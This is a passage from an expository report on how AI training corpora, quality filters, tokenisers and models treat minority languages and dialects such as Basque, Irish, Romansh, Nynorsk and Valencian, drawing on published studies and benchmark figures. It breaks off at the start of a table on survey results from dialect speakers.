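Schoolbooks probably shape a corpus mainly indirectly. Publishers seldom put them on the open web, but some of the people who learn to spell from them later write news and encyclopaedia articles.

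About 300,000 people in the Italian province of South Tyrol use German dialects as their main everyday language. These dialects are also common in informal writing, but crawlers cannot reach private messages, and Platzgummer and colleagues report that the dialects are largely absent from training data.

### How many words each language has

The *Salamandra Technical Report* gives the number of words that the Barcelona models saw in each language, including repetitions:

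| Language | Words (millions) | Share of corpus | Times repeated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 938,844 | 41.7% | 1 |
| Spanish | 373,005 | 16.6% | 2 |
| Catalan | 39,127 | 1.7% | 2 |
| Galician | 7,216 | 0.32% | 2 |
| Basque | 4,960 | 0.22% | 2 |
| Welsh | 158 | 0.007% | 1 |
| Irish | 157 | 0.007% | 1 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 51 | 0.002% | 1 |

The team used the Basque text twice, so the actual supply of Basque text is about 2.5 billion words, still some sixteen times the Irish supply. Irish is an official language of a state and of the European Union, so official status alone doesn't produce a large corpus. Part of the difference arose because the Barcelona team gave priority to the languages of Spain and worked with local organisations to find more Basque, Galician and Occitan, while nobody made a similar effort for Irish in this project.

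This repetition, which engineers call oversampling, changes the balance between languages but not within a language. If 98% of the Basque sentences are in the standard variety, repeating the corpus leaves the figure at 98%.

The team tried to cover the full range of Catalan by drawing on Central, Valencian and Balearic sources. However, the language table counts all Catalan together, so it doesn't show how much of the text is in each variety. Nynorsk has its own row because it has its own language code, which makes the imbalance in Norwegian easy to see. The row labelled "Norwegian", presumably almost all Bokmål, has 7,853 million words, about 155 times as many as the Nynorsk row. Platzgummer and colleagues call such codes a gatekeeper because it is nearly impossible to track how much of a variety a corpus contains without one.

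### How a quality filter works

Much of the web is useless for training, including duplicated privacy notices, computer code, pornography and pages of search terms. Every project therefore needs a way to discard text automatically. One common method is a classifier, a small program that learns from examples to sort documents into two groups.

The best-studied classifier of this kind is the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its model of 2020. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. For examples of good text they took 240 million words, in equal parts from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that users of the forum Reddit had recommended. For examples of bad text they took 240 million words at random from Common Crawl. The classifier then gives each new document a score

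P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)),

where xᵢ records how often a given word or short word sequence occurs in the document, wᵢ is the weight that training gave it, and b is a constant. Words that are more typical of the good examples get positive weights, and words more typical of the random pages get negative ones. The rebuilt classifier sorted about 92% of unseen text correctly.

In this procedure, "high quality" means "resembles the reference texts", and nobody judges whether a text is well written. A developer's view of good language therefore enters the corpus through the choice of reference texts. If such a filter for Romansh used official documents as the reference, *betg*, the Rumantsch Grischun word for "not", would get a positive weight. The Sursilvan word, *buca*, would get no weight, or a negative one if it appeared mainly in the random pages. A well-written Sursilvan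 story would then score below a dull cantonal notice, even if the developer had no opinion about Sursilvan.

### Whose writing a filter keeps

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools to find out whose writing it favours. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher on average. Each effect was small. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a score one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, all the measured features of the schools and their areas explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

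Topic and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while the use of "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The pronoun result matters for minority languages because dialect is most likely to appear in conversation, where people also say "I" and "you".

The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets got similar scores. Pulitzer Prize-winning poems and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that anyone who builds a corpus adopts some language ideology and should at least state it.

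*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 more recent filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts in this variety than texts in mainstream white American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so using Wikipedia this way does not always disadvantage a non-standard variety.

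A weakness of this test is that a program picked out the African American texts. When native speakers checked the program's choices in another corpus, they found features of the variety in fewer than a third of the texts it had classified with the most confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so some of the 13 filters may simply have been removing junk. Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on transcripts of real conversations, and most of the filters rated these above song lyrics and social media posts. Such transcripts are rare online, so the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. That fits Basque and Irish too, where most of the dialect text is missing before any filter runs.

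Direct tests on minority languages are harder to find. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that filtering removes minority dialects and smaller languages. One reason it gives is that language identifiers are unreliable for them. Another is that some filters score a text by how well a small model predicts it, and a model trained on only a little text of one kind predicts all other text poorly.

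The nearest thing to a measured case is *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)* (Lane, 2026), which used dictionary pronunciations from Wiktionary to score how well a recording matches the expected sounds. With one reference pronunciation per word, native speakers from the Gaeltacht, the Irish-speaking districts, had an error rate of 0.61, against 0.23 for speakers of unknown background. Much of the collection comes from learners, and filtering it by this score would have removed many of the native speakers first. Lane noticed the problem in time and concluded that any such filter must compare speakers with the pronunciation of their own dialect.

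Good evidence supports strict filters. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) cites an English corpus in which a tenth of the text, chosen by a classifier, gave results as good as the whole. A similar filter for 20 languages needed only 15% of the text to match the full set. That is a large saving for a public project with limited computing time.

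Many languages have too little good text to train their own quality filters, so developers have begun to adapt English ones. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that the adapted filters do as well as native ones and introduce no English-centred bias. It also reports that scores shift for languages outside the filter's training data. If a project uses the same cut-off for every language, a language with a lower average score would lose more of its text.

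Developers can change a cut-off. The Barcelona team lowered its usual cut-off from 0.8 to 0.2 for its Spanish medical, scientific and legal collections. A project that wanted more dialect text could similarly lower the cut-off for dialect sources.

Strict filtering may also help less for a small language. Azurmendi and colleagues cite earlier Basque work in which models trained on rougher web text did about as well as those trained on a carefully collected corpus.

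### BERnaT: adding non-standard Basque

Azurmendi and colleagues at the HiTZ centre ran the most direct experiment on what happens when developers put non-standard text back into the training data. They first measured how much of it each source contained. They used a classifier to label every sentence as standard or non-standard, then averaged the non-standard share over the documents in each source.

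| Source | Words (millions) | Non-standard sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 51 | 0.1% |
| Egunkaria, a daily newspaper | 39 | 0.3% |
| EusCrawl, mostly news sites | 359 | 0.4% |
| Colossal OSCAR, web crawl | 105 | 1.8% |
| CulturaX, web crawl | 541 | 1.9% |
| HPLT, web crawl | 120 | 3.0% |
| Booktegi, literature | 3 | 7.3% |
| Social media posts | 188 | 14% |
| Classical writers, 16th century to 1975 | 21 | 73% |

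The first seven sources make up the existing standard corpus. The last two form a new "diverse" corpus of 338 older books and 11 million posts by about 13,000 people. The team thinks the first two web crawls contain less non-standard Basque than the third because their makers cleaned them more thoroughly. Even on social media, about six sentences in seven count as standard.

The team then trained models of three sizes (51, 124 and 355 million parameters) on the standard corpus, the diverse corpus, and both together, for a total of nine models. These are *encoders*, which turn a text into numbers so that another program can classify or label it. They don't generate text, so the experiment tests how well a model handles non-standard Basque, not which variety it would produce.

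More varied text made training unstable. The parameter updates grew out of control until the team reduced the step size, and it then used the smaller size for all the models to keep the comparison fair. This may have slightly reduced the standard models' performance, since they could probably have been trained with larger steps.

Nine of the test tasks use standard Basque, such as sorting news stories by topic or finding names. Six use other kinds, including tweets, messages to a chatbot, dialect sentences and texts from the 15th to the 18th century. The average scores, out of 100, were:

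| Training text | Standard tasks: 51M | 124M | 355M | Diverse tasks: 51M | 124M | 355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.10 | 75.33 | 76.83 | 70.30 | 71.26 | 73.13 |
| Diverse | 71.66 | 72.44 | 74.48 | 69.91 | 71.43 | 71.87 |
| Both | 73.56 | 75.42 | 77.88 | 70.59 | 71.28 | 73.77 |

The largest model did best on both kinds of task when trained on the mix, which Azurmendi and colleagues present as their main finding. The smallest model scored slightly lower overall with the mix than with standard text alone (72.37 against 72.58), and the middle-sized model scored about the same with either. The researchers think a larger model has the capacity to absorb the variation, while a small one does better if it specialises. Mixed training also helped more on tasks with few task-specific training examples, which is encouraging for small languages, where such examples are scarce.

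The mixed model's gain on standard tasks comes entirely from coreference, in which a model has to work out which words refer to the same person or thing. The mixed model scored 69.73 on this task and the standard model 58.04, but on the other eight standard tasks taken together, the mixed model was about 0.3 points behind. Larger standard models also did worse at coreference than smaller ones, which suggests that scores on this task are erratic. The results support a more modest claim, that adding non-standard text to the training data of a large enough model does little or no harm to its standard Basque. This is still useful, because fear of such harm is a common reason for leaving the text out.

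On the diverse tasks, the large mixed model improved on the standard one in five cases out of six. The exception was the only one built around present-day dialects. In this task, called natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Other researchers had rewritten the test sentences in three dialects, and the large models answered correctly this often:

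| Training text | Central | Western | Navarrese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.47% | 72.50% | 69.84% |
| Diverse | 64.64% | 58.75% | 61.90% |
| Both | 75.13% | 72.08% | 66.67% |

All three models did best on the central dialect, which is closest to the standard, and the added diversity did not help with any dialect. But the differences between the first and last rows are tiny. The percentages fit a split of the 894 test items into 591 central, 240 western and 63 Navarrese. If that is the split, the mixed model gave five fewer correct answers than the standard model, two of them in Navarrese.

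Dialect doesn't seem to have caused the diverse-only model's drop, because that model also did about ten points worse on the standard version of the task. Azurmendi and colleagues point to the training for this task, which used 392,000 examples machine-translated from English. With so many examples in standard Basque, the earlier training on tweets and old books may have had little effect.

The mix also contained less dialect than its name suggests. Weighting each source's non-standard share by its word count gives a rough figure of 5% for the mixed corpus, even though the team used every social media post twice. Little of that 5% is likely to teach a model how people in Navarre speak today, since 17th-century sermons and tweets full of slang also count as non-standard. A fairer test would need recent dialect writing or transcribed speech.

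### What non-standard spelling costs

The same experiment shows how much a tokeniser favours the spelling it has seen most. *Token fertility* is the average number of tokens that a tokeniser needs for one word, and lower is better. Azurmendi and colleagues trained one tokeniser on each mix:

| Tokeniser trained on | Standard text | Diverse text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| Diverse text | 1.37 | 1.42 |
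| Both | 1.30 | 1.45 |

With the standard tokeniser, diverse text takes about 26% more tokens per word than standard text. At these rates, a context window of 8,192 tokens, the size in the two smaller Salamandra models, would hold about 6,350 words of standard Basque but 5,060 words of diverse Basque. Commercial providers often charge by the token, so people who write in dialect may also pay more, which Platzgummer and colleagues call a "tokenization tax". Users of a free public model don't pay this charge, but someone still has to pay for the processors.

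Splitting a word into more pieces can also hide its structure. Platzgummer and colleagues give the example of the Irish word *ionchomharthú* ("tokenisation"), which one widely used English tokeniser splits into *ion*, *cho*, *m*, *hart* and *hú*. These splits don't match the parts that make up the word, and they divide *mh* and *th*, each of which stands for a single sound.

The Basque figure of 26% is an average over tweets and old books, which contain slang, abbreviations and Spanish words, so the increase for a consistent dialect spelling could be larger or smaller. Training the tokeniser on both standard and diverse text narrowed the gap with little effect on standard text. The count for diverse text fell from 1.62 tokens to 1.45, while that for standard text rose from 1.29 to 1.30.

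### Does balanced data remove the bias?

The obvious way to correct a corpus that favours one variety is to collect equal amounts of each. Irish speech recognition is a good test of this because Irish has no spoken standard and a team at Trinity College Dublin has recordings from all three main dialects.

Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, trained 12 versions of a system that turns speech into text, each time changing how many hours of each dialect it heard. They measured the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words. Four of the versions show the pattern:

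| Training speech | Ulster | Connacht | Munster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours of each dialect | 37.4 | 32.5 | 30.7 |
| The same, plus 30 hours of Ulster | 31.0 | 28.6 | 25.8 |
| 46 hours of each dialect | 26.3 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| 46 hours of Connacht and Munster, no Ulster | 46.1 | 28.0 | 22.8 |

Balancing the training data across dialects helped Ulster speakers a great deal. Their error rate was 26.3 with balanced data and 46.1 when Ulster Irish was left out. But they still had the most errors, even when the system was trained on nearly three times as much Ulster Irish as either of the other dialects.

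The likely explanation is that recordings of one dialect help speakers of some dialects more than others. Connacht Irish lies geographically between the other two and sounds more like Munster Irish, so a Connacht speaker benefits from Munster recordings, while an Ulster speaker, whose dialect is more distant, depends on Ulster ones. Equal hours of recordings from each dialect therefore don't support all speakers equally, and the team concluded that it should collect extra Ulster speech.

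The error rates are high because the researchers left out a component that predicts likely word sequences from written text. They worried that Irish text, which has no dialect labels, might add its own bias that they could not separate from the rest.

These systems are now old, but later work by the same team supports the same conclusion. In *Fotheidil*, Lonergan, Saratxaga and colleagues (2025) started with 398 hours of transcribed speech, in which Ulster was the least represented dialect. They added 3,230 hours of untranscribed Irish-language radio, including a programme with mainly Ulster speakers. They transcribed the radio with the existing system and used those imperfect transcripts to train a new one. The Ulster error rate fell from 18.5 to 15.3, the largest improvement for any group.

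After a further step with a text-based language model, the rates were 12.7 for Ulster, 11.6 for Connacht and 8.8 for Munster. The gap between Ulster and Munster halved, from 7.7 points to 3.9. The rate for learners and other non-native speakers was 10.4, now lower than the rates for native speakers from Ulster and Connacht.

Radio archives of this kind exist because earlier policy paid for broadcasting in Irish, so policy can supply the dialect speech that the written record lacks. Volunteer collections may lack it too. Lane's synthetic voice learned from 12,311 volunteer recordings, of which 8,451 leaned towards Munster pronunciation and 229 towards Ulster. All attempts to give the voice an Ulster accent failed. Training it on those of its own samples that the scoring program rated highest even raised the share of clips that sounded closest to Munster from 86% to 89%. Lane argues that a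 better algorithm won't fix this without more Ulster speech.

People outside the Dublin team cannot easily check whether a system treats the dialects equally, because neither of the two main public test sets for Irish speech has dialect labels. Raj and Conway (2026) used both sets to compare 12 speech systems in *BlasBench*. They describe the speakers in one of the sets, FLEURS, as native, but Lonergan and colleagues describe them as mostly non-native.

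### Machine-written text

Lonergan and colleagues also noticed that the Irish sentences in FLEURS look like machine translations from English. If they are right, developers have been testing Irish systems partly on Irish that no person wrote.

Wikipedia in small languages has the same problem on a larger scale. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that Kenneth Wehr, a young German, took over the Greenlandic edition around 2021 and began by deleting almost everything in it. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but according to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to the site in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and many were machine-translated, first by experimental Greenlandic programs and later by tools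 such as Google Translate. Wikipedia's language committee accepted a proposal to close the edition, partly because the nonsense could misrepresent the language.

Greenlandic is an extreme case, but other Wikipedia editions have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences in Inuktitut, a related language of Canada, contained machine-translated passages. These estimates don't show how much of this text any model was trained on.

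The damage from a badly polluted Wikipedia edition depends on how much other text a language has. Wikipedia makes up about 4% of the standard Basque corpus and 8% of the text that Lonergan and colleagues used for Irish in 2025, so most of either corpus would remain intact. A language with no online newspaper archive has far less text to dilute the polluted pages. If a company trains its translation system on those pages, the system learns from earlier systems' mistakes, and enthusiasts can then use it to produce more pages.

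Quality filters are poorly suited to catching machine-written text. A classifier like the one for GPT-3 uses Wikipedia as its standard for good text, so it may well accept a machine-written article in neutral encyclopaedic prose and reject a Greenlander's forum post. The Barcelona team lists human-produced content among the requirements for its sources, but this is hard to check in 35 languages. Wehr could recognise the Greenlandic articles as nonsense because he had studied the language. A project without a fluent reader on its staff would probably have kept them.

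## Which variety the model writes

A corpus may mix several varieties, but a model has to write each answer in one of them. Models usually understand a variety better than they write it. They can also imitate a variety by writing the standard one and adding a few regional words or endings. The result may look like real dialect to outsiders but probably not to native speakers.

### Understanding Romansh and writing it

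Romansh allows unusually clear measurements because the same texts exist in all six written varieties. For *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2025) hired native speakers to translate 998 passages from German and forbade them to use AI tools. The passages come from news sites, fan fiction, social media and YouTube transcripts.

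The team then had existing systems translate the passages in both directions and compared the results with the human versions. It used ChrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of letters two texts share. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model of June 2025, scored between 68.5 and 77.7 when it translated the six varieties into German. In the other direction, it scored 66.0 for Rumantsch Grischun and 43.7 for Sutsilvan. The scores in the two directions are not directly comparable, because one set compares German texts and the other Romansh texts, but the spread between varieties was much wider when the model wrote Romansh (22 points) than when it read it (9 points).

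Gemini's Sutsilvan output scores lower than human translations into two other varieties. Measured against the same Sutsilvan reference, the human translation into Sursilvan scores 54.5 and the one into Rumantsch Grischun scores 47.5. Supertext, a commercial translation system that officially supports only Rumantsch Grischun, scores 43.5, practically the same as Gemini, without attempting Sutsilvan.

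Models don't understand all varieties equally well either. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested embedding models, which turn a text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. In one example, the model has to place a Sursilvan sentence that means "The doctor believes the treatment works" closer to that English sentence than to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The models were generally less accurate on Romansh varieties with fewer speakers. They all have fewer than 600 million parameters, though, so a large chatbot may well be less sensitive to the variety.

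### Reading a confusion matrix

In their later study, Vamvas and colleagues scored translations into Romansh with BLEU, which compares whole words. For each length n from one to four, let pₙ be the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. Then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and falls towards 0 as the output gets shorter. The counts run over the whole test, since a single short sentence often has no matching four-word sequence and would score zero.

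A correct word in a neighbouring variety's spelling counts as a miss, which makes BLEU useful for telling varieties apart. Vamvas and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for each variety in turn and scored every output against all six references. The result is a *confusion matrix*, with a row for each request and a column for each reference. Two of its rows are:

| Request | Rumantsch Grischun | Sursilvan | Sutsilvan | Surmiran | Puter | Vallader |
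|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | 39.8 | 18.1 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 15.4 |
| Sutsilvan | 27.2 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 13.5 |

When asked for Sutsilvan, the model produced text that matched Rumantsch Grischun best, at 27.2. Sutsilvan has the lowest score in the second row, slightly below even the two Engadine varieties, whereas it would have the highest if the model had followed the request.

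When the request changed from Rumantsch Grischun to Sutsilvan, the match with Rumantsch Grischun fell by 12.6 points, while the match with Sutsilvan rose by only 1.3. So the model moved away from the standard without getting much closer to the idiom. In a second version of the matrix, which covers only half of the passages, the Sutsilvan score is 10.6 and the Rumantsch Grischun score is 22.0, a smaller gap but still about two to one.

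A dictionary check supports the same reading. Vamvas and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate a large amount of German into Sutsilvan. A Sutsilvan dictionary contained only about 58% of the words Gemini wrote, compared with 88.5% of the words in texts by Sutsilvan writers. Some of this gap comes from subject matter, since dictionary coverage was also 8 to 13 points lower for Gemini's Sursilvan than for human Sursilvan. But that leaves much of the 30-point gap in Sutsilvan, which suggests that Gemini borrowed many of the words from other varieties or invented them.

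### Do newer models do better?

Vamvas and colleagues divided the test in two. They used the first half for choosing models and prompts, and the second half for the final results. On the second half, three Gemini models got these BLEU scores for translation from German:

| Variety | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | 40.3 | 45.3 | 40.9 |
| Sursilvan | 28.0 | 37.1 | 34.2 |
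| Vallader | 27.3 | 36.1 | 29.8 |
| Puter | 22.0 | 34.7 | 30.4 |
| Surmiran | 16.9 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Sutsilvan | 10.6 | 17.3 | 14.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro improved most on the smaller varieties. Its attempt at Sutsilvan was closer to the Sutsilvan reference than to any other, but only slightly (17.3 against 16.4 for Rumantsch Grischun). Gemini 3.7 Flash, despite its higher version number, was still closer to Rumantsch Grischun. Current models may do better, but judging by these results, a newer model isn't necessarily better at Sutsilvan.

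The scores for GPT-4o and Apertus come from the first half and are averages over the six varieties, so they don't belong in the same table. From German into Romansh, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 22.7, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at 23.6. Apertus, the Swiss public model, scored 13.7. From Romansh into German, GPT-4o scored 48.3, Gemini 51.2 and Apertus 35.6. Apertus scored lower than the commercial models in both directions, and all three scored lower when writing Romansh than when translating from it.

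### Three possible reasons

Vamvas and colleagues offer three explanations for why models read Romansh so much better than they write it, and call all of them speculative.

Related languages help a model more with reading than with writing. A model trained on Italian can guess from *detto* ("said") what *ditg*, *detg* and *getg* mean, but Italian doesn't help it choose which of the three belongs in a Surmiran sentence.

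Another reason is that Romansh is less uniform than German. A German sentence has several good Romansh translations, spread across six spellings, and the model has to keep to one spelling for the whole text. Vamvas and colleagues assume this reason matters most, because the confusion matrix shows models shifting towards the varieties with more text.

Third, rare spellings take more tokens, so the model makes more predictions per word when it writes Romansh. Each prediction is a chance to slip into a more common spelling, and one slip makes the next more likely.

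The experiment below gives some support to the second explanation. A much smaller model learned to keep the varieties apart when it was given labelled text in each, although its tokeniser wasn't designed for Romansh. But the small model also saw far more Romansh in proportion to its size, so the experiment can't show whether the larger model's problem is a lack of labels or simply a lack of text.

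### Teaching a model to write the idioms

If a model reads Romansh well and writes it badly, it makes sense to let it do only the reading. This is the idea behind the method that Vamvas and colleagues used:

1. They collected about 140 million words of Romansh that people had written or spoken. The twelve sources include web pages, the newspaper *La Quotidiana*, news from the Romansh broadcaster RTR, schoolbooks, municipal documents and plays.
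2. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated all of this into German. Each Romansh text now had a German counterpart, and the mistakes were mostly on the German side.
3. A classifier labelled each Romansh text with its variety.
4. They added about 23 million words of existing German and Romansh translations and dictionary entries, and used everything to fine-tune NLLB, a small translation model by Meta with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it a separate marker for each variety, so that a request for Puter and one for Vallader look different to the model.
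5. Native speakers rated the results without knowing which system had produced them.

The labels matter because the model learns from them what "Sutsilvan" means. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (Model, Ahmadi and Vamvas, 2026) introduces the classifier, which relies mostly on sequences of up to four letters. It was right 97% of the time on average for news, broadcasts and schoolbooks, the kinds of text it had learned from.

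The fine-tuned model scored 40.5 for Sutsilvan, 23 points more than Gemini 3 Pro. It scored between 43.0 and 48.4 for the other varieties, so Sutsilvan users now get nearly the same quality as users of those varieties. The model also writes the variety requested, since its Sutsilvan output scored 40.5 against the Sutsilvan reference and no more than 10.1 against any other.

The version that scored 40.5 included dictionary entries in every request to Gemini, which made the requests very long and cost about $1,260. A plainer prompt scored 40.6 and cost about $315, so the dictionaries were hardly worth the money. All four runs in the study cost about $2,400. These figures cover only Gemini fees, not the researchers' wages or the decades of work by the journalists and teachers who wrote the Romansh.

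The team also tried the reverse and had Gemini translate German texts into Romansh to create more training material. This lowered the small model's scores for the lowest-resource idioms. Trained only on human translations and dictionaries, it scored 29.2 for Sutsilvan, higher than any Gemini model. After training on Gemini's Romansh as well, it scored about 12. The classifier recognised only 17% of Gemini's Sutsilvan translations as Sutsilvan, so the small model had been trained on a great deal of text that wasn't in the variety.

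The Romansh finding also holds for Norwegian. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) compares models trained on native Norwegian text with models trained on machine translations. Those trained on native text did better on idioms and on quiz questions about local matters, in both Bokmål and Nynorsk.

BLEU measures how closely a model's wording matches one translator's, so the human ratings are an important check. Seventeen native speakers, two to five for each variety, scored the fluency of each sentence or short passage from 0 to 6, with instructions to count words from a neighbouring idiom as errors. A good Puter text would get 0 if the request was for Vallader.

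On average, the raters scored the fine-tuned model above Gemini 3 Pro in 66% of direct comparisons and below it in 11%. The difference was largest for Sutsilvan and smallest for Rumantsch Grischun. The raters scored the human translations above the fine-tuned model in 56% of comparisons and below it in 22%. With so few raters per variety, the exact percentages could easily change, but raters who judged the same texts mostly ranked the systems in the same order.

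This system only translates, so it can't answer a question or help with homework. A chatbot would have to write in Sutsilvan without a German text to follow. One workaround would be to have a chatbot answer in German and translate the answer with this system. The reader would get correct Sutsilvan, but the content would still be that of the German answer.

### What Apertus did for the six varieties

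The first Apertus included some Romansh in the training after pretraining, and this was presumably the version that scored 13.7. As with the translator, the examples for version 1.5, 5,000 for each variety, pair Romansh from existing texts with machine-generated German.

The translator learned from about half a million Sutsilvan segments, averaging nine words each. Apertus is a much larger model that already knows some Romansh, so it may need fewer examples, but the translator study gives a reason to doubt that 5,000 examples are enough for Sutsilvan. Computing the same confusion matrix for Apertus 1.5 would be an easy way to find out.

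Apertus also gives each variety the same number of examples, whereas the translator's data remained very uneven, with about fifteen times as many words in Rumantsch Grischun as in Sutsilvan. The translator still wrote Sutsilvan nearly as well as the other varieties. This suggests that equal amounts of data matter less than clear labels and enough real text in the smallest variety.

### Bokmål and Nynorsk

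*NorEval* (2025), a collection of 24 tests for Norwegian models, reports that an estimated 10–15% of Norwegians write Nynorsk and that Norwegian law requires at least 25% of written public service information to be in it. The state also maps how much Bokmål and Nynorsk its own websites contain, and the National Library of Norway's *Målfrid 2026* (2026) is a corpus from that project. The legal duty to publish in Nynorsk therefore also produces training text.

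The duty covers only a small part of what people write. *Small Languages, Big Models* (Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 billion words of Bokmål and 0.5 billion of Nynorsk for NorMistral-11B, a University of Oslo model. Nynorsk made up about 2% of the Norwegian text, far below its share of either public information or the population. The team repeated the scarcer text up to 16 times to narrow the gap. Even 0.5 billion words of Nynorsk is about a hundred times what the Romansh translator had for Sutsilvan.

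The model's results differ a lot between tasks:

| Task | Bokmål | Nynorsk |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions from the broadcaster NRK | 63.7 | 71.9 |
| Elementary world knowledge | 77.9 | 77.8 |
| Everyday reasoning | 61.0 | 51.6 |
| Summaries of news articles | 45.0 | 32.6 |
| Translation from English | 58.8 | 48.0 |

The model only picks an answer in the first three tasks, but it has to write in the last two, and in both of those it scores 11 to 12 points lower in Nynorsk than in Bokmål. The summaries are the fairest comparison because the test has the same content in both standards. Samuel and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the model was trained on too little Nynorsk.

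Seven of the eight models that Samuel and colleagues tested scored higher on the quiz's Nynorsk questions than on its Bokmål ones. The exception, Mistral-Nemo, is a mostly English model that scored 47.4 in Bokmål and 47.2 in Nynorsk. The most likely explanation is that the Nynorsk questions are easier or concern better-documented subjects, since Samuel and colleagues single out the summaries as the perfectly parallel test, which suggests that the quiz questions differ between the two varieties. NorEval, which tested 19 models, found broadly the same pattern. Models generally did better in Bokmål on reasoning, world knowledge and truthfulness, but not on the quiz or on completing Norwegian idioms.

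A model can also recognise Nynorsk almost perfectly and still write it badly. NorMistral-11B scored 98.2 on a test of telling Bokmål, Nynorsk, Danish and Swedish apart.

### Do the models mix the two?

The clearest case of mixing comes from speech recognition. *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus* (2022) describes systems that wrote a mixture of the two standards because they learned from transcripts in both, about 13% of them in Nynorsk. The paper notes that Nynorsk has about the same share in the population, so the mixture in a sense represents Norwegians as a group, though not how each of them writes. It concludes that many users need a transcript in one standard or the other.

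Chatbots also sometimes answer in the wrong language. In NorEval's manual review of 100 answers from instruction-tuned models, 23% were in the wrong language, usually English, Swedish, Danish or a mix of them. For translation into Nynorsk, the figure was 12%, but that is only three of 25 answers. NorEval suggests naming the written standard in the instruction, which is easy for a developer to do, though a Nynorsk user shouldn't have to remember it every time.

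Developers can also train models to be consistent. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) includes guidelines for people who rate a model's Norwegian. Under these guidelines, a fluent text should keep to Bokmål or Nynorsk, depending on the prompt, and should sound like a native speaker wrote it, not like a translation from English. The Romansh raters had similar instructions. If developers use such ratings in training, the model learns to avoid mixing. Most people want that consistency in an official letter, but it leaves less room for writers who mix on purpose.

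In October 2024 the Language Council of Norway (Språkrådet), the state's advisory body on language, had ChatGPT write in both Norwegian standards and counted the formal errors. It found two to three errors per 320-word page in Bokmål and about eight in Nynorsk (*Rapport fra test av språkroboter 2025*, 2025). The council thinks these figures slightly understate the problem, because it didn't count clumsy or unidiomatic phrasing. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, so the figures are better evidence of a gap between the standards than of the gap's size today.

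The gap has practical consequences because Norway wants its public bodies to use AI. The language council, Språkrådet, insists in *Språkstatus 2025* (2025) that such systems must follow the official written norms. The National Library of Norway (2026) has since released Borealis, a family of models tuned for Bokmål, Nynorsk and English. Like the first Latxa, it is based on a foreign model, in this case Google's Gemma 3. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) reports that at a launch of new Borealis models in August 2026, the head of the company that supplies the computing power imagined a ninth-grader asking a school chatbot for help with homework. A pupil whose school teaches in Nynorsk would easily understand a fluent answer in Bokmål, but it would be of little use as an example for writing an essay.

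### Valencian, a variety without its own code

Valencian is much harder to trace through a model than Nynorsk because it shares one international language code with Catalan. A developer who sorts text by code will group the two together, as the Barcelona team did in its figures for Salamandra.

Treating Valencian as a form of Catalan in effect follows the official Valencian academy, which considers them one language. The model's spelling probably follows the academy too, because public bodies use the official norm and much of the Valencian text a developer can find is on their websites. Supporters of the rival Norms of El Puig would then see a model that treats their language as a dialect of Catalan and spells it by the academy's rules, even if nobody at the supercomputing centre took a position in the dispute.

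The more ordinary risk also affects users of the official norm. A model trained on pooled Catalan text may answer a request for Valencian in Central Catalan, or in Central Catalan with *xiquet* in place of *nen* ("child"). A good score in Catalan doesn't rule this out. The Romansh test could easily be adapted to check for it. Translators would put the same passages into Central Catalan and into Valencian under each of the two norms, and a confusion matrix would show which of the three a model writes.

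### When a user writes in dialect

In all these tests, someone told the model which variety to use, but users often don't. If a Basque speaker types a question in the dialect of Bizkaia, the model could answer in that dialect or in Batua, the standard.

Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, asked speakers of German dialects, and of Low German, a regional language of northern Germany, which tools they would find useful. They received 327 complete answers in autumn 2023. The shares in favour were:

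| Tool | Understands dialect | Answers in dialect |
|---|---|---|
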